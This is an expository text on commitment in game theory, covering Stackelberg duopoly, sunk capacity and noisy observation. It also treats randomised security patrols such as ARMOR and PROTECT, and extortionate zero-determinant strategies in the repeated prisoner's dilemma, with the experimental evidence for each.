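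The leader earns the most by producing 6 units. Expanding is profitable because the follower cuts its output by half a unit for each unit the leader adds, so the price falls only half as fast as it would if the follower's output stayed fixed. (In price competition, the follower may be able to undercut the leader instead, and the leader can earn less than the follower.) Compared with simultaneous choice, the leader earns 2 more, the follower earns 7 less, and customers pay 3 instead of 4. A leader who stops at 5 units gets three quarters of the gain and costs the follower only 3.75, which will matter when the followers are people who can resent the loss.

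The leader has the same temptation as the player who commits to Down in the first two-by-two game. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader could raise its profit from 18 to 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5. If the leader can reverse its extra production, the follower will foresee this cut and both firms will end up back at 4 units each.

### Capacity that the firm has already paid for

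Wako and Ohta note in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations* that a firm that wants to lead must invest aggressively and irrevocably, for instance by building up stock or constructing a plant. They credit this point to the economists Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit. Dixit's work on entry deterrence treats a plant as a sunk cost, money the firm cannot recover whatever it does next.

To add such a plant to the example, suppose that each unit of capacity costs 3, that running it costs nothing, and that the price is now 15 − *Q*. A firm that has yet to pay for its capacity makes 12 − *Q* on each unit, as before. But the incumbent, the firm already in the market, has built capacity for 6 units. It can't get its 18 back by producing less, so it cares only about revenue. Its best response to a rival's 3 units is therefore (15 − 3)/2 = 6, and it no longer wants to cut back. The rival still has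 to pay for capacity, so its best response to 6 units is 3. The incumbent earns a profit of 18 and the rival earns 9.

Cheap capacity is a weaker commitment. If capacity costs *r* per unit and the price is 12 + *r* − *Q*, the largest output the incumbent would actually produce against a rival is 4 + 2*r*/3, which is only about 4.67 units at *r* = 1. A bigger plant would stand partly idle, and a rival who understood the incumbent's costs would ignore the excess. An expensive plant is also a weak commitment if the incumbent could resell it at full price, because the cost isn't sunk.

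Sunk capacity can also keep the rival out of the market. Suppose capacity again costs 3 per unit, but the rival must also pay a fixed 10 to enter. It would enter if it expected to earn 16 before that fee, but not if it expected 9, which is what it would earn against an incumbent producing 6 units. An incumbent that has already built capacity for 6 units therefore faces no competitor and earns 36, twice what it would earn as a leader with a follower.

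Committing early can be a disadvantage when demand is uncertain, as Wako and Ohta mention. Suppose the price in the market without costs will be either 7 − *Q* or 17 − *Q*, with equal probability. A leader that must choose before learning which still does best with 6 units and earns an average of 18, because the follower adjusts to the demand it sees. If both firms instead wait until they know demand and then choose simultaneously, each earns an average of 18.8. If the two possible prices are instead 8 − *Q* and 16 − *Q*, waiting yields an average of 17.8, slightly less than leading.

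Von Stackelberg doubted that a leader and a follower would keep their roles. According to Wako and Ohta, he expected the follower, who earns less, to try again to dominate sooner or later. If both firms try to lead and each makes 6 units, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. He called this a Bowley duopoly, after the British economist Arthur Bowley.

In Wako and Ohta's model, two retailers buy from one producer, who would pay for that collision because it profits when they overproduce. With retail demand of 12 − *Q* and no production costs, the producer earns 27 if one retailer leads and the other follows, and 36 if both try to lead. It can therefore pay each retailer a rebate of 4.5, which is what a leading retailer would earn, and still keep 27. If it instead had one retailer lead and compensated only the follower, it would keep 24.75. Wako and Ohta point to the rebates that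 the Japanese companies Ajinomoto and Asahi Breweries pay to retailers in markets with endless price-cutting. These rebates fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because manufacturers have other reasons to give them.

### A follower who may misread the leader

So far we have assumed that the follower sees the leader's output perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of the follower misreading that output, such as one in a million, eliminates the leader's advantage.

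If the follower relies on a report of the leader's output that is occasionally wrong, there is no equilibrium in which the leader makes 6 units for certain. In such an equilibrium, the follower would know that the leader always makes 6, so it would treat a report of 4.5 as a mistake and make 3 as usual. But if the follower makes 3 whatever the report shows, the leader would do better to make 4.5. The same reasoning rules out every definite output except 4, which is the leader's best response to a follower who makes 4 regardless of the report. If the report were always right, the argument would fail, because the follower would believe a report of 4.5 and act on it.

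Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's claim depends on considering only pure strategies. His game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium that comes close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. Huck and Müller illustrate this with a similar game in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998). The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

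| | Follower: small output | Follower: ordinary output |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: large output** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader: ordinary output** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

Let ε be the probability that the report is wrong. In the mixed equilibrium, the leader also chooses the ordinary output with probability ε. A report of "ordinary" is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower gets 2.80 on average from either reply. The follower can therefore mix its replies, giving way to a report of "ordinary" just often enough to make the leader indifferent between its two outputs. A report of "large" is almost certainly true, so the follower always gives way to it.

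Huck and Müller's formulas imply that with 1% noise, the follower gives way to a report of "ordinary" 49% of the time and the leader averages 4.78 marks. With 10% noise, the follower gives way 37.5% of the time and the leader averages 4.60. The leader would get 4.80 with perfect observation and 3.20 if both chose simultaneously, so it keeps almost all of its advantage. Bagwell had derived the mixed equilibria of his own example, so the dispute is over which equilibrium to expect. Under Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection, players settle on the one that favors the leader.

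A simpler way around Bagwell's argument is to drop its assumption that the leader never produces the wrong output by accident. If the leader accidentally produces the ordinary output more often than reports are wrong, a report of "ordinary" is more likely to be true than false. The follower then has good reason to act on it, and the leader has good reason to choose the large output.

A small cost of observing the leader's output undermines commitment, as noise does. A follower who is already sure of the leader's output won't pay to check it, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to keep its output high. *The Fragility of Commitment* proves that in many standard games, including Stackelberg's, this leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the leader's move were invisible. The value of commitment returns if the players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential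 Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that commitment can also keep its full value when players are rational, in a mixed equilibrium of a contest where the second mover chooses how precise a signal to buy.

### How people respond to a leader

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's result at Humboldt University in Berlin with the game above. Twenty pairs of students played with perfect reports of the leader's choice, 20 with 1% noise and 20 with 10% noise. Each student played five rounds in the same role, against a new opponent each time. In the noisy versions, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower responded before opening the envelope. Another 11 pairs played ten rounds with 10% noise.

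| Chance of a wrong report | Leaders choosing the large output, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction fails as the players gain experience, though it looks plausible in the first round with 10% noise, when most leaders did not try to lead. In his pure equilibrium, followers ignore the report and always choose the ordinary output. But followers who received a report of "large" chose the ordinary output in only 16 of 212 cases. They mostly treated the report as accurate, and leaders learned to expect this.

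Oddly, leaders exploited their position less with perfect reports than with 1% noise. With perfect reports, leaders chose the ordinary output 23 times, and only three of those choices followed a bad experience with the large output. Huck and Müller, who watched the sessions, thought that the players had understood the game by the second round and were getting bored.

The followers in that version also usually gave way, refusing in 8 of 77 cases, or about 10%. Many of these refusals came from one follower, who refused in every round from the second on. At that refusal rate, a leader who chooses the large output averages 4.47 marks, compared with 3.20 from simultaneous play.

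However, Huck and Müller designed the game to limit the role of fairness. No outcome gives the players equal payoffs, and the two equilibrium outcomes are similarly unequal, so a follower who refuses isn't defending an even split. Refusing also costs the follower 1.60 marks to take 3.20 from the leader. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether followers act on what they see, but it isn't a demanding test of whether they tolerate a greedy leader.

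A follower has much more reason to punish the leader in von Stackelberg's duopoly, because an equal split of 16 each is available and punishment costs the follower little. If the leader makes 6 units and the follower makes *k* units more than its best response, the follower earns 9 − *k*² and the leader 18 − 6*k*. Half a unit of excess costs the follower 0.25 and the leader 3, which leaves the leader with 15. Any excess above a third of a unit leaves the leader with less than the 16 it would have earned without leading.

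In *Stackelberg beats Cournot* (2001), Huck, Müller and Normann compared leader-follower markets with simultaneous ones, with some participants keeping the same partner and others changing partners. Followers often punished leaders who tried to exploit their position. Given these responses, leaders would have been much better off producing less than the theory prescribes. Total output was still higher than in the simultaneous markets, whether or not participants changed partners, so having a leader benefited customers more reliably than it benefited the leader.

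The overproduction was milder when followers did not always see the leader's choice. In *Noisy leadership*, Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002) ran experimental duopolies in which the follower saw either the leader's exact output or nothing. In theory, seeing nothing weakens the leader's advantage less than seeing a false report, because a follower who sees an unexpected output knows that it is real. In the duopoly with price 12 − *Q*, a leader with an even chance of being seen should make 4.8 units and earn 17.28, which is nearly two thirds of the extra profit it would gain if it were always seen. In the experiments, the leader's advantage grew with the chance of being seen, but leaders did not fully exploit it, and informed followers tended to produce slightly more than their best response.

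In *Who acts more like a game theorist*, Müller and Tan (2011) had groups and individuals play in a Stackelberg market. When the market was repeated, the groups' behavior was further from the theoretical prediction than the individuals'. Groups usually make firms' decisions, so firms may not be less emotional than individual students.

*Contests with sequential moves* (2024) tested every possible order of moves among three players who invest to win a contest. Later movers resisted by answering large investments with large ones of their own, and the first movers learned to accommodate them. In theory, the first mover should invest so heavily that the later ones hold back.

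## Security patrols that announce their odds

A firm that leads wants its rival to know exactly how much it will produce, but a police force can't reveal where tomorrow's patrol will be, because an attacker could then strike somewhere else. The force can instead commit to a mixed strategy by fixing the probability that the patrol will be in each place and drawing each day's schedule at random. An attacker who watches for months can learn these probabilities, but not where the patrol will be on a given day.

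Milind Tambe, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, led the group that wrote such scheduling software for Los Angeles International Airport. In *Security from chaos* (2008), he said that terrorists who obtained the program and all its inputs would be no more likely to guess the schedule than to roll one particular combination with 50 dice.

### Finding the best odds

Suppose an airport has two terminals, A and B, and one patrol. If the attacker strikes a guarded terminal, the attack fails and both sides score zero. If the attacker strikes an unguarded terminal, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 3 at A or 1 at B. When the patrol is at A with probability *a*, the attacker expects to gain 1 − *a* from striking A and *a* from striking B. The defender expects to lose 3(1 − *a*) if the attacker strikes A and *a* if the attacker strikes B.

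If the attacker knows nothing about the odds, the two sides in effect choose simultaneously. In the only equilibrium, the patrol splits its time evenly, which leaves the attacker indifferent between the terminals. The attacker strikes A one time in four, which leaves the defender indifferent about where to put the patrol. The defender loses 0.75 on average.

| Share of time at A | Attacker's payoff at A | Attacker's payoff at B | Target | Defender's loss |
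|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | A | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | either | 1.5 or 0.5 |
| 51% | 0.49 | 0.51 | B | 0.51 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 | B | 0.6 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 | B | 0.75 |

If the defender visibly commits to guarding A 51% of the time, the attacker goes to B and the defender's loss falls to 0.51. This schedule is almost the same as in equilibrium, but the defender gains because the attacker knows it and so never strikes A, where an attack does three times the damage. Dividing the patrol's time in proportion to the damage, with 75% at A, is worse because the attacker already avoids A at 51%, and the extra time there leaves B less guarded.

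The method of finding the Stackelberg value by taking the follower's moves one at a time comes from *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006), by Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm. Each step is a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve these quickly. Let *u* be the leader's payoff and *v* the follower's. For one particular follower's move *j*, the programme finds the probabilities *x*ᵢ of the leader's moves that

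maximise Σᵢ *x*ᵢ *u*(*i*, *j*)

subject to Σᵢ *x*ᵢ *v*(*i*, *j*) ≥ Σᵢ *x*ᵢ *v*(*i*, *k*) for every other follower's move *k*,

where the probabilities are not negative and add up to 1. The constraint ensures that *j* is a best response. At the airport, the programme for A requires *a* to be at most one half, and the smallest loss is 1.5. The programme for B requires *a* to be at least one half, and the smallest loss is 0.5. The defender therefore aims for an attack on B, and guards A slightly more than half the time to break the tie.

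Real patrols have too many possible schedules to list. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) point out in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that two dogs that each work two hours in any of seven terminals already have 2,401. They instead give each target a single probability of having a guard, which is enough because the payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target has one. Different types of attacker add difficulty. With four types and eight terminals, Conitzer and Sandholm's method would need a programme for each of the 4,096 combinations of replies. Jain and colleagues solve one larger programme instead, and can handle thousands of flights in under 15 minutes.

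### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

The airport's police began using the group's software, called ARMOR, in August 2007. It sets the times and places of checkpoints on the roads into the airport and assigns bomb-sniffing dog patrols to terminals. Police experts supply the payoffs, which depend on factors such as passenger numbers, and estimate how likely each type of attacker is. Officers can force or forbid a particular checkpoint but have chosen to leave the schedules as they are.

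*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the police used to staff one checkpoint a day, leave it in place all day and rotate through a fixed sequence. An attacker could easily have worked out the sequence and picked a day when the road had no checkpoint.

By January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles. They found 30 drug offences in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before police began using the software. Jain and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this increase, because the number of checkpoints also changed. According to Taylor and colleagues, a larger budget allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once, which would have found more drugs regardless of their locations. People who drive to an airport with drugs have probably not studied the odds of meeting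 a checkpoint, so even a fair comparison would be weak evidence about attackers who have.

Jain and colleagues also compared the schedules in their own model. Three dogs on ARMOR's schedule scored 1.11 on average, while six dogs assigned to terminals with equal probability scored −1.47. The gap is large, but the comparison uses the same payoffs and perfectly rational attacker as ARMOR's optimisation, so the uniform schedule could not have scored higher with an equal number of dogs.

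Laboratory tests are better evidence because people chose the targets. Experimenters paid volunteers according to how well they did in a game where they tried to steal treasure from pirates. Some volunteers saw the pirates' whole strategy for guarding the treasure, and others saw none of it. Taylor and colleagues report that ARMOR's schedules beat the uniform ones in every condition, often by a wide margin. They acknowledge that volunteers may not behave like terrorists.

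Nobody ran a controlled trial at the airport. Jain and colleagues explain that alternating between old and new schedules would not work, since attackers respond to what they have seen over a long period. Taylor and colleagues add that turning off a security measure to see what happens may be unethical. Researchers also cannot measure deterrence directly, because they would need to know how many attacks did not take place.

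Taylor and colleagues would count an attack that moves from the airport to another target as a success for ARMOR. That is reasonable for the airport police, but a government would have to subtract the damage at the other target. The defender in the two-terminal example owns both terminals and benefits because it counts the loss at B, whereas an airport that diverts an attacker to a railway station doesn't count the loss there.

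### When nobody is watching

The airport police do not publish their odds, so an attacker has to estimate them by watching. An attacker would need about 9,600 daily observations, or 26 years, to estimate a probability near one half to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Getting within ten points takes about 96 days. An attacker could therefore plausibly detect that a patrol is at A 60% of the time, but not the theoretically better 51%.

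The defender in the example loses nothing by preparing for an observant attacker, even if the attacker turns out not to be watching. If the attacker strikes A one time in four, as in the equilibrium, the defender loses 0.75 on average under every patrol schedule. More generally, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) found in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the best schedule to commit to is also an equilibrium schedule if any patrol that can guard a set of targets can also guard any subset of them.

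If the defender can reduce protection at one target without changing it at others, the best schedule to commit to is also an equilibrium schedule. If a committed schedule left the attacker a higher payoff than the minimum the defender could hold it to, the defender could do better. It could start from a schedule that holds the attacker to that minimum, then slightly reduce protection at the attacker's favourite targets so that they remain its favourites. The attacker would still strike one of them, but each would have more protection than under the committed schedule. The best schedule therefore holds the attacker to the minimum, and in these games any schedule that does so is an equilibrium schedule.

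The condition holds at Los Angeles airport, where each dog or checkpoint guards one place at a time. It fails for the US air marshals, undercover armed officers who must fly complete tours that return them to where they started. Korzhyk and colleagues considered letting marshals pose as civilians on some flights, but the marshals would have to commit to doing nothing during a hijacking, and attackers would have to believe them.

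Tambe's group built a second program, IRIS, to assign marshals to international flights. Tsai, Rathi and colleagues (2009) described it in *IRIS* as delivered and under test, and Jain and colleagues report that limited use began in October 2009. Officials rate general attributes of flights instead of each flight, which in one test cut the values they had to enter from 10,284 to 114. The marshals' service evaluated IRIS internally and told the researchers that it met the requirements, but gave no details.

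Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which a marshal who guards flights in pairs needs a different schedule depending on whether the attacker can see it. The marshal can guard flights 1 and 2, or flights 3 and 4. The attacker wants to attack only flights 1 and 2, and the defender would much rather it chose flight 1. Guarding flights 1 and 2 more often deters attacks on flight 1 faster than attacks on flight 2, so the best commitment guards them only half the time and sends the marshal to flights 3 and 4 for the rest. The attacker then chooses flight 1, and the defender's payoff is 9.5. If the attacker can't see the schedule, the defender has no reason to guard flights 3 and 4. In equilibrium the marshal always guards flights 1 and 2, the attacker chooses flight 2, and the defender gets −2. A defender who uses the committed schedule against an attacker who expects the equilibrium one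 gets −2.5.

Such cases seem to be rare. In randomly generated games with tours, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the committed schedule almost always belonged to an equilibrium. Exceptions became fairly common when the attacker could strike several targets at once. This seriously limits how far the finding applies to air marshals, since the hijackers of September 11, 2001 took four planes.

### Attackers who make mistakes

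An attacker may also see the odds and still choose badly. At 51%, the attacker gives up only 0.02 by striking A instead of B, but the defender then loses 1.47 instead of 0.51. Economists often describe imperfect choice with a model called quantal response, in which people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If *G*ᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from target *i*, the probability of an attack there is

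*q*ᵢ = exp(λ*G*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ*G*ⱼ).

When λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target.

Suppose λ is 10 in the two-terminal example, so that the attacker is 2.7 times as likely to choose a target worth 0.1 more. The defender now loses 1 on average with an even split of the patrol's time, and only slightly less, 0.94, with the 51% schedule. The defender does best by guarding A about 62% of the time, which lowers the average loss to 0.66. The extra time at A makes the attacker's mistakes rarer and less harmful.

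PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard has used to schedule boat patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011, was the first of these systems to include such an attacker. In *PROTECT*, An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) divided the port into nine areas. Each patrol starts and ends at the base and carries out shorter or longer activities in the areas it visits. Coast Guard experts thought λ could fall anywhere in a broad range, which the researchers set at 0.5 to 4. They chose a schedule designed for λ = 1.5 because it did best on average across that range. In simulations it also outperformed a schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker, by a wider margin when crews sometimes failed to carry out the planned patrols.

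An and colleagues treated the defender's losses as equal to the attacker's gains because estimating them separately would have taken more work. This makes the game zero-sum, so commitment gains the defender nothing against a perfectly rational attacker, and any advantage PROTECT has over an equilibrium schedule depends on attackers making mistakes. The model has no equivalent of the diversion from A to B in the two-terminal example.

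The Coast Guard's patrol records show that before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another, and the most valuable areas did not consistently get the most visits. Afterwards, the quiet day disappeared and the valuable areas received steady attention. A Coast Guard team playing the attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began to report illicit activity, which they had no documented reports of before, although the number of boats had not increased. However, the crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, so the improvements can't all be attributed to the schedule.

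In later work, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) model an attacker whose next choice depends on which earlier attacks succeeded or failed (*Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg security games*). Such an attacker may respond more to personal experience than to the announced odds, which makes a carefully balanced announcement less useful.

### Whether the systems are still in use

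It is unclear whether any of the three programs is still running. According to an undated U.S. Coast Guard web page, the Boston station still uses PROTECT, but the page's wording matches that of the Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012). In socalTECH's *Armorway Applies Game Theory To Real Life* (2015), the start-up Armorway said that the air marshals and the Coast Guard were using its game-theoretic software. Jain and colleagues reported in 2010 that ARMOR had been in use for more than two years.

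GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016), an audit for the US Congress, found that the service first divided its resources between domestic and international flights without considering risk, and did not document why it chose particular foreign destinations. A program like IRIS can only optimise the use of the marshals and flights that officials give it. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2024) reported that the service had by then largely carried out the audit's recommendations. At a hearing that September, recorded in House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Future of FAMS* (2025), Representative Shri Thanedar said that the service now bases assignments on intelligence and risk assessments. IRIS also started from estimates of risk, so his description could apply to either a randomised schedule or one that an attacker could predict.

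## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A patrol schedule keeps the same odds whatever the attacker did the day before. When the same two players meet repeatedly, one can instead commit to odds that depend on what both did in the previous round. The rule stays fixed but rewards some of the opponent's moves and punishes others.

The usual game for studying such rules is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect.

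| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, even though each player would get 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated. Commitment doesn't help here, because the follower defects whatever the leader has committed to. But if the players meet repeatedly, the follower's move can affect what the leader does next, so a leader who commits to the right rule can make it worthwhile for the follower to cooperate.

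A rule that remembers only the last round is a list of four probabilities of cooperating: after both players cooperated, after only the opponent defected, after only the player defected, and after both defected. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0).

### How one player can fix the split

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player with such a rule can force a linear relation between the two average scores, whatever the opponent does. One of their examples is the rule (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). If *x* is the average score of the player who uses it and *y* is the opponent's, then in the long run

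*x* − 1 = 3(*y* − 1).

Each player's surplus is their score minus the 1 point from mutual defection. This rule gives its user three times the opponent's surplus. Press and Dyson call such rules extortionate, and the 3 is the extortion factor.

We can see why the relation holds by comparing what the extortioner did in one round with the probability that they will cooperate in the next. After mutual cooperation, for example, the probability falls from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26.

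| Extortioner's move, opponent's move | Change in extortioner's cooperation | Extortioner's surplus | Opponent's surplus | Extortioner's surplus minus three times the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | −4/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | −13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Defect, cooperate | +7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is always 26 times the change in cooperation. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The last column therefore also averages zero, so the extortioner's surplus is three times the opponent's. This argument doesn't depend on how the opponent plays, so the relation holds even against an opponent with a longer memory or a cleverer plan.

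Press and Dyson proved the result by choosing probabilities that make a certain determinant vanish, and so named the rules zero-determinant strategies. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) restates it in terms of the changes in the table. For an extortion factor χ, the rule is

(1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0),

where φ sets how strongly the extortioner reacts and can be at most 1/(4χ + 1). The example has χ = 3 and φ = 1/26. With χ = 1 and φ = 1/5, the formula gives tit-for-tat, which enforces equal scores.

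Other zero-determinant rules fix the opponent's score outright, at any level from 1 to 3. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) gives the example (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds every opponent to an average score of 2. No player can fix their own score this way.

### Why a self-interested learner gives in

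With an extortion factor of 3, the opponent always gets a quarter of the joint surplus over mutual defection, so it can raise its own score only by raising the total. The players together get 2 if both defect, 5 if one cooperates and 6 if both do, so cooperating raises the total immediately. It also makes the extortioner more likely to cooperate in the next round. That probability rises from 1/2 to 11/13 if the extortioner cooperated in the current round, and from 0 to 7/26 if it defected. The opponent's best response is therefore to cooperate every time.

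The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. It averages 41/11, or about 3.73, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The opponent averages 21/11, or about 1.91.

Press and Dyson call an opponent evolutionary if it adjusts its play to raise its own score without considering that the extortioner might also change. They simulated such an opponent against an extortion factor of 5, with the opponent changing its strategy in small steps that improved its score. In all ten runs they show, it ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 while the extortioner scored 3.94. They did not prove that an evolutionary opponent always ends up cooperating fully.

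The opponent has to learn from its long-run average, because defecting still pays more in any single round. (A no-regret learner of the usual kind, which takes the other player's past moves as given, would learn to defect.)

There is also a limit to how much an extortioner can gain. As the extortion factor grows, the extortioner's best possible score approaches 4.33, but the opponent's score approaches 1, which the opponent can get by defecting.

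### When refusing makes sense

An opponent who understands the scheme may refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the opponent always defects instead of always cooperating, the opponent scores 0.91 less per round and the extortioner scores 2.73 less.

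If the extortioner responds to refusal by switching to a fair rule, both players can get 3 a round, which is 1.09 more than the opponent gets by giving in. Fifty rounds of fair play would then make up for the losses from 60 rounds of refusal. In a 500-round game, refusing for the first 60 rounds would be worthwhile if the chance of the extortioner switching were above about 11%. But if the extortioner has fixed the rule and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, that chance is zero and refusing only lowers the opponent's payoff.

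Press and Dyson advise an extortioner to leave the strategy running unattended when the opponent merely learns, but to stay and watch an opponent who understands the situation, since the extortion factor may have to be lowered. However, an opponent who knows that the extortioner is watching has a reason to refuse, because refusing may bring the factor down. Against someone who cares only about their own score, the extortioner would do better to leave and make sure the opponent knows it, while staying is useful against people who would refuse anyway.

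Extortion can be profitable even if some opponents refuse. Suppose a fraction *e* of opponents always defect against an extortion factor of 3 and the rest cooperate fully. The extortioner averages 3.73 − 2.73*e*, which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation if *e* is below about 27%.

### People against extortionate programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, and paid them 10 euro cents a point. They did not tell the students that the opponent was a program or how long the game would last.

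The strongly extortionate program had a factor of 3 but reacted more sharply than Press and Dyson's example. Its probabilities of cooperating were (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), so it never cooperated right after the student defected. A mildly extortionate program had a factor of 1.5. Two generous programs instead fell short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by 3 or 1.5 times as much as the student did. Against all four programs, students would have earned the most by always cooperating.

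Both extortionate programs outscored the students they played, but earned less than the generous programs. Strong and mild extortion averaged 1.92 and 2.08 points a round, while strong and mild generosity averaged 2.37 and 2.35. Students cooperated 34.2% of the time with the extortionate programs and 67.7% with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing generosity. Fewer than 14% of those facing extortion cooperated fully.

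A student who cooperated ten percentage points less with the strong extortioner lost 0.11 points a round and lowered the program's score by 0.29, close to the three-to-one ratio that the rule enforces. Sixty rounds may have been too few for students to work out their best response, but Hilbe and colleagues point out that the generous programs were just as complicated, yet students cooperated with them much more. More than half of the students also said that a wish for equality had influenced their decisions. Full cooperation with a generous program brings equal scores as well as the highest earnings, but with an extortioner it produces the most unequal result.

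In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison with 256 students at Zhejiang University. They used the same strong extortion and strong generosity strategies, but varied the length of the game and whether students knew their opponent was a computer program.

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Students not told about the program** | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |
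| **Students told about the program** | No significant difference | Extortion earned more (2.94 against 2.26) |

Extortion won only when students had a long time to learn and knew that they faced a program. In that condition, their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Students who played 500 rounds without knowing that they faced a program cooperated less over time.

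The informed students also retaliated much less. They still cooperated 61% of the time after the extortioner defected, according to an earlier version of the study, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015). In Hilbe's experiment, people cooperated only 22% of the time after a defection, across all four programs.

Knowing that the opponent was a fixed program could have reduced refusals for two reasons. People may care less about fairness when no person is profiting at their expense, or they may realise that refusing cannot change the program. Participants learned from the instructions both that the opponent was a computer program and that it was fixed, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a human known to follow a fixed strategy would do as well. If the first explanation is right,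 people would still resist someone who had committed to an extortionate rule.

The extortioner's score of 2.94 is also slightly below the 3 from mutual cooperation. It rose to 3.13 in the last 60 rounds, but part of the extortioner's overall lead came from the generous program's poor result. Students cooperated with the generous program only 65% of the time, which lowered its score a lot but theirs only a little.

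### When people do the extorting

Human extortioners can change course, but some don't. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people played 49 rounds in pairs, and some could win a 10-euro bonus for doing better than their partner. Partners of the extortioners often defected in protest, at their own expense, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. Not counting the bonus, the extortioners earned less than the more generous players in games without one. The bonus gave them an outside reason to hold firm, much as the bet did for Schelling's house buyer.

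Power over the partner has a similar effect. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* included a version of the game in which some players could replace their partners. The 13 who extorted their partners averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for the 16 who did not, and the extorted partners cooperated at least as much as the others. However, the players chose whether to extort, so those who did may have had more compliant partners to begin with.

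D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people often try to get more than their partners but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation.

### Extortioners among themselves

If both players use an extortion factor of 3, each one's surplus has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. They end up defecting against each other and getting 1 point a round. This resembles a game of chicken in which both drivers remove their steering wheels and crash, except that the players reach the bad outcome more slowly.

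Adami and Hintze argue that extortion fails in an evolving population because successful strategies spread and increasingly meet copies of themselves, and extortioners score poorly against each other. In a population of extortioners with a factor of 3, a newcomer who always cooperates averages 1.91 while the extortioners get 1 from each other, so cooperators start to spread.

Adami and Hintze show a related weakness in the zero-determinant rule that holds every opponent to 2. They matched it with Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The zero-determinant rule averages about 2.45 against Pavlov, so it wins every match. But it also holds its own copies to 2, while Pavlov players get 3 from each other. Pavlov therefore took over the population whatever the starting proportions. The zero-determinant rule could survive if its users recognised each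 other by some signal and cooperated, but opponents might then evolve to imitate that signal.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that evolution favours generous rules over extortionate ones. Starting from extortion, their simulated populations of 100 moved towards rules that always return cooperation and punish defection only mildly. When they allowed every rule with a one-round memory, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous rules than expected by chance. Extortion did well only in very small populations, for instance in a population of two, where only beating the opponent matters.

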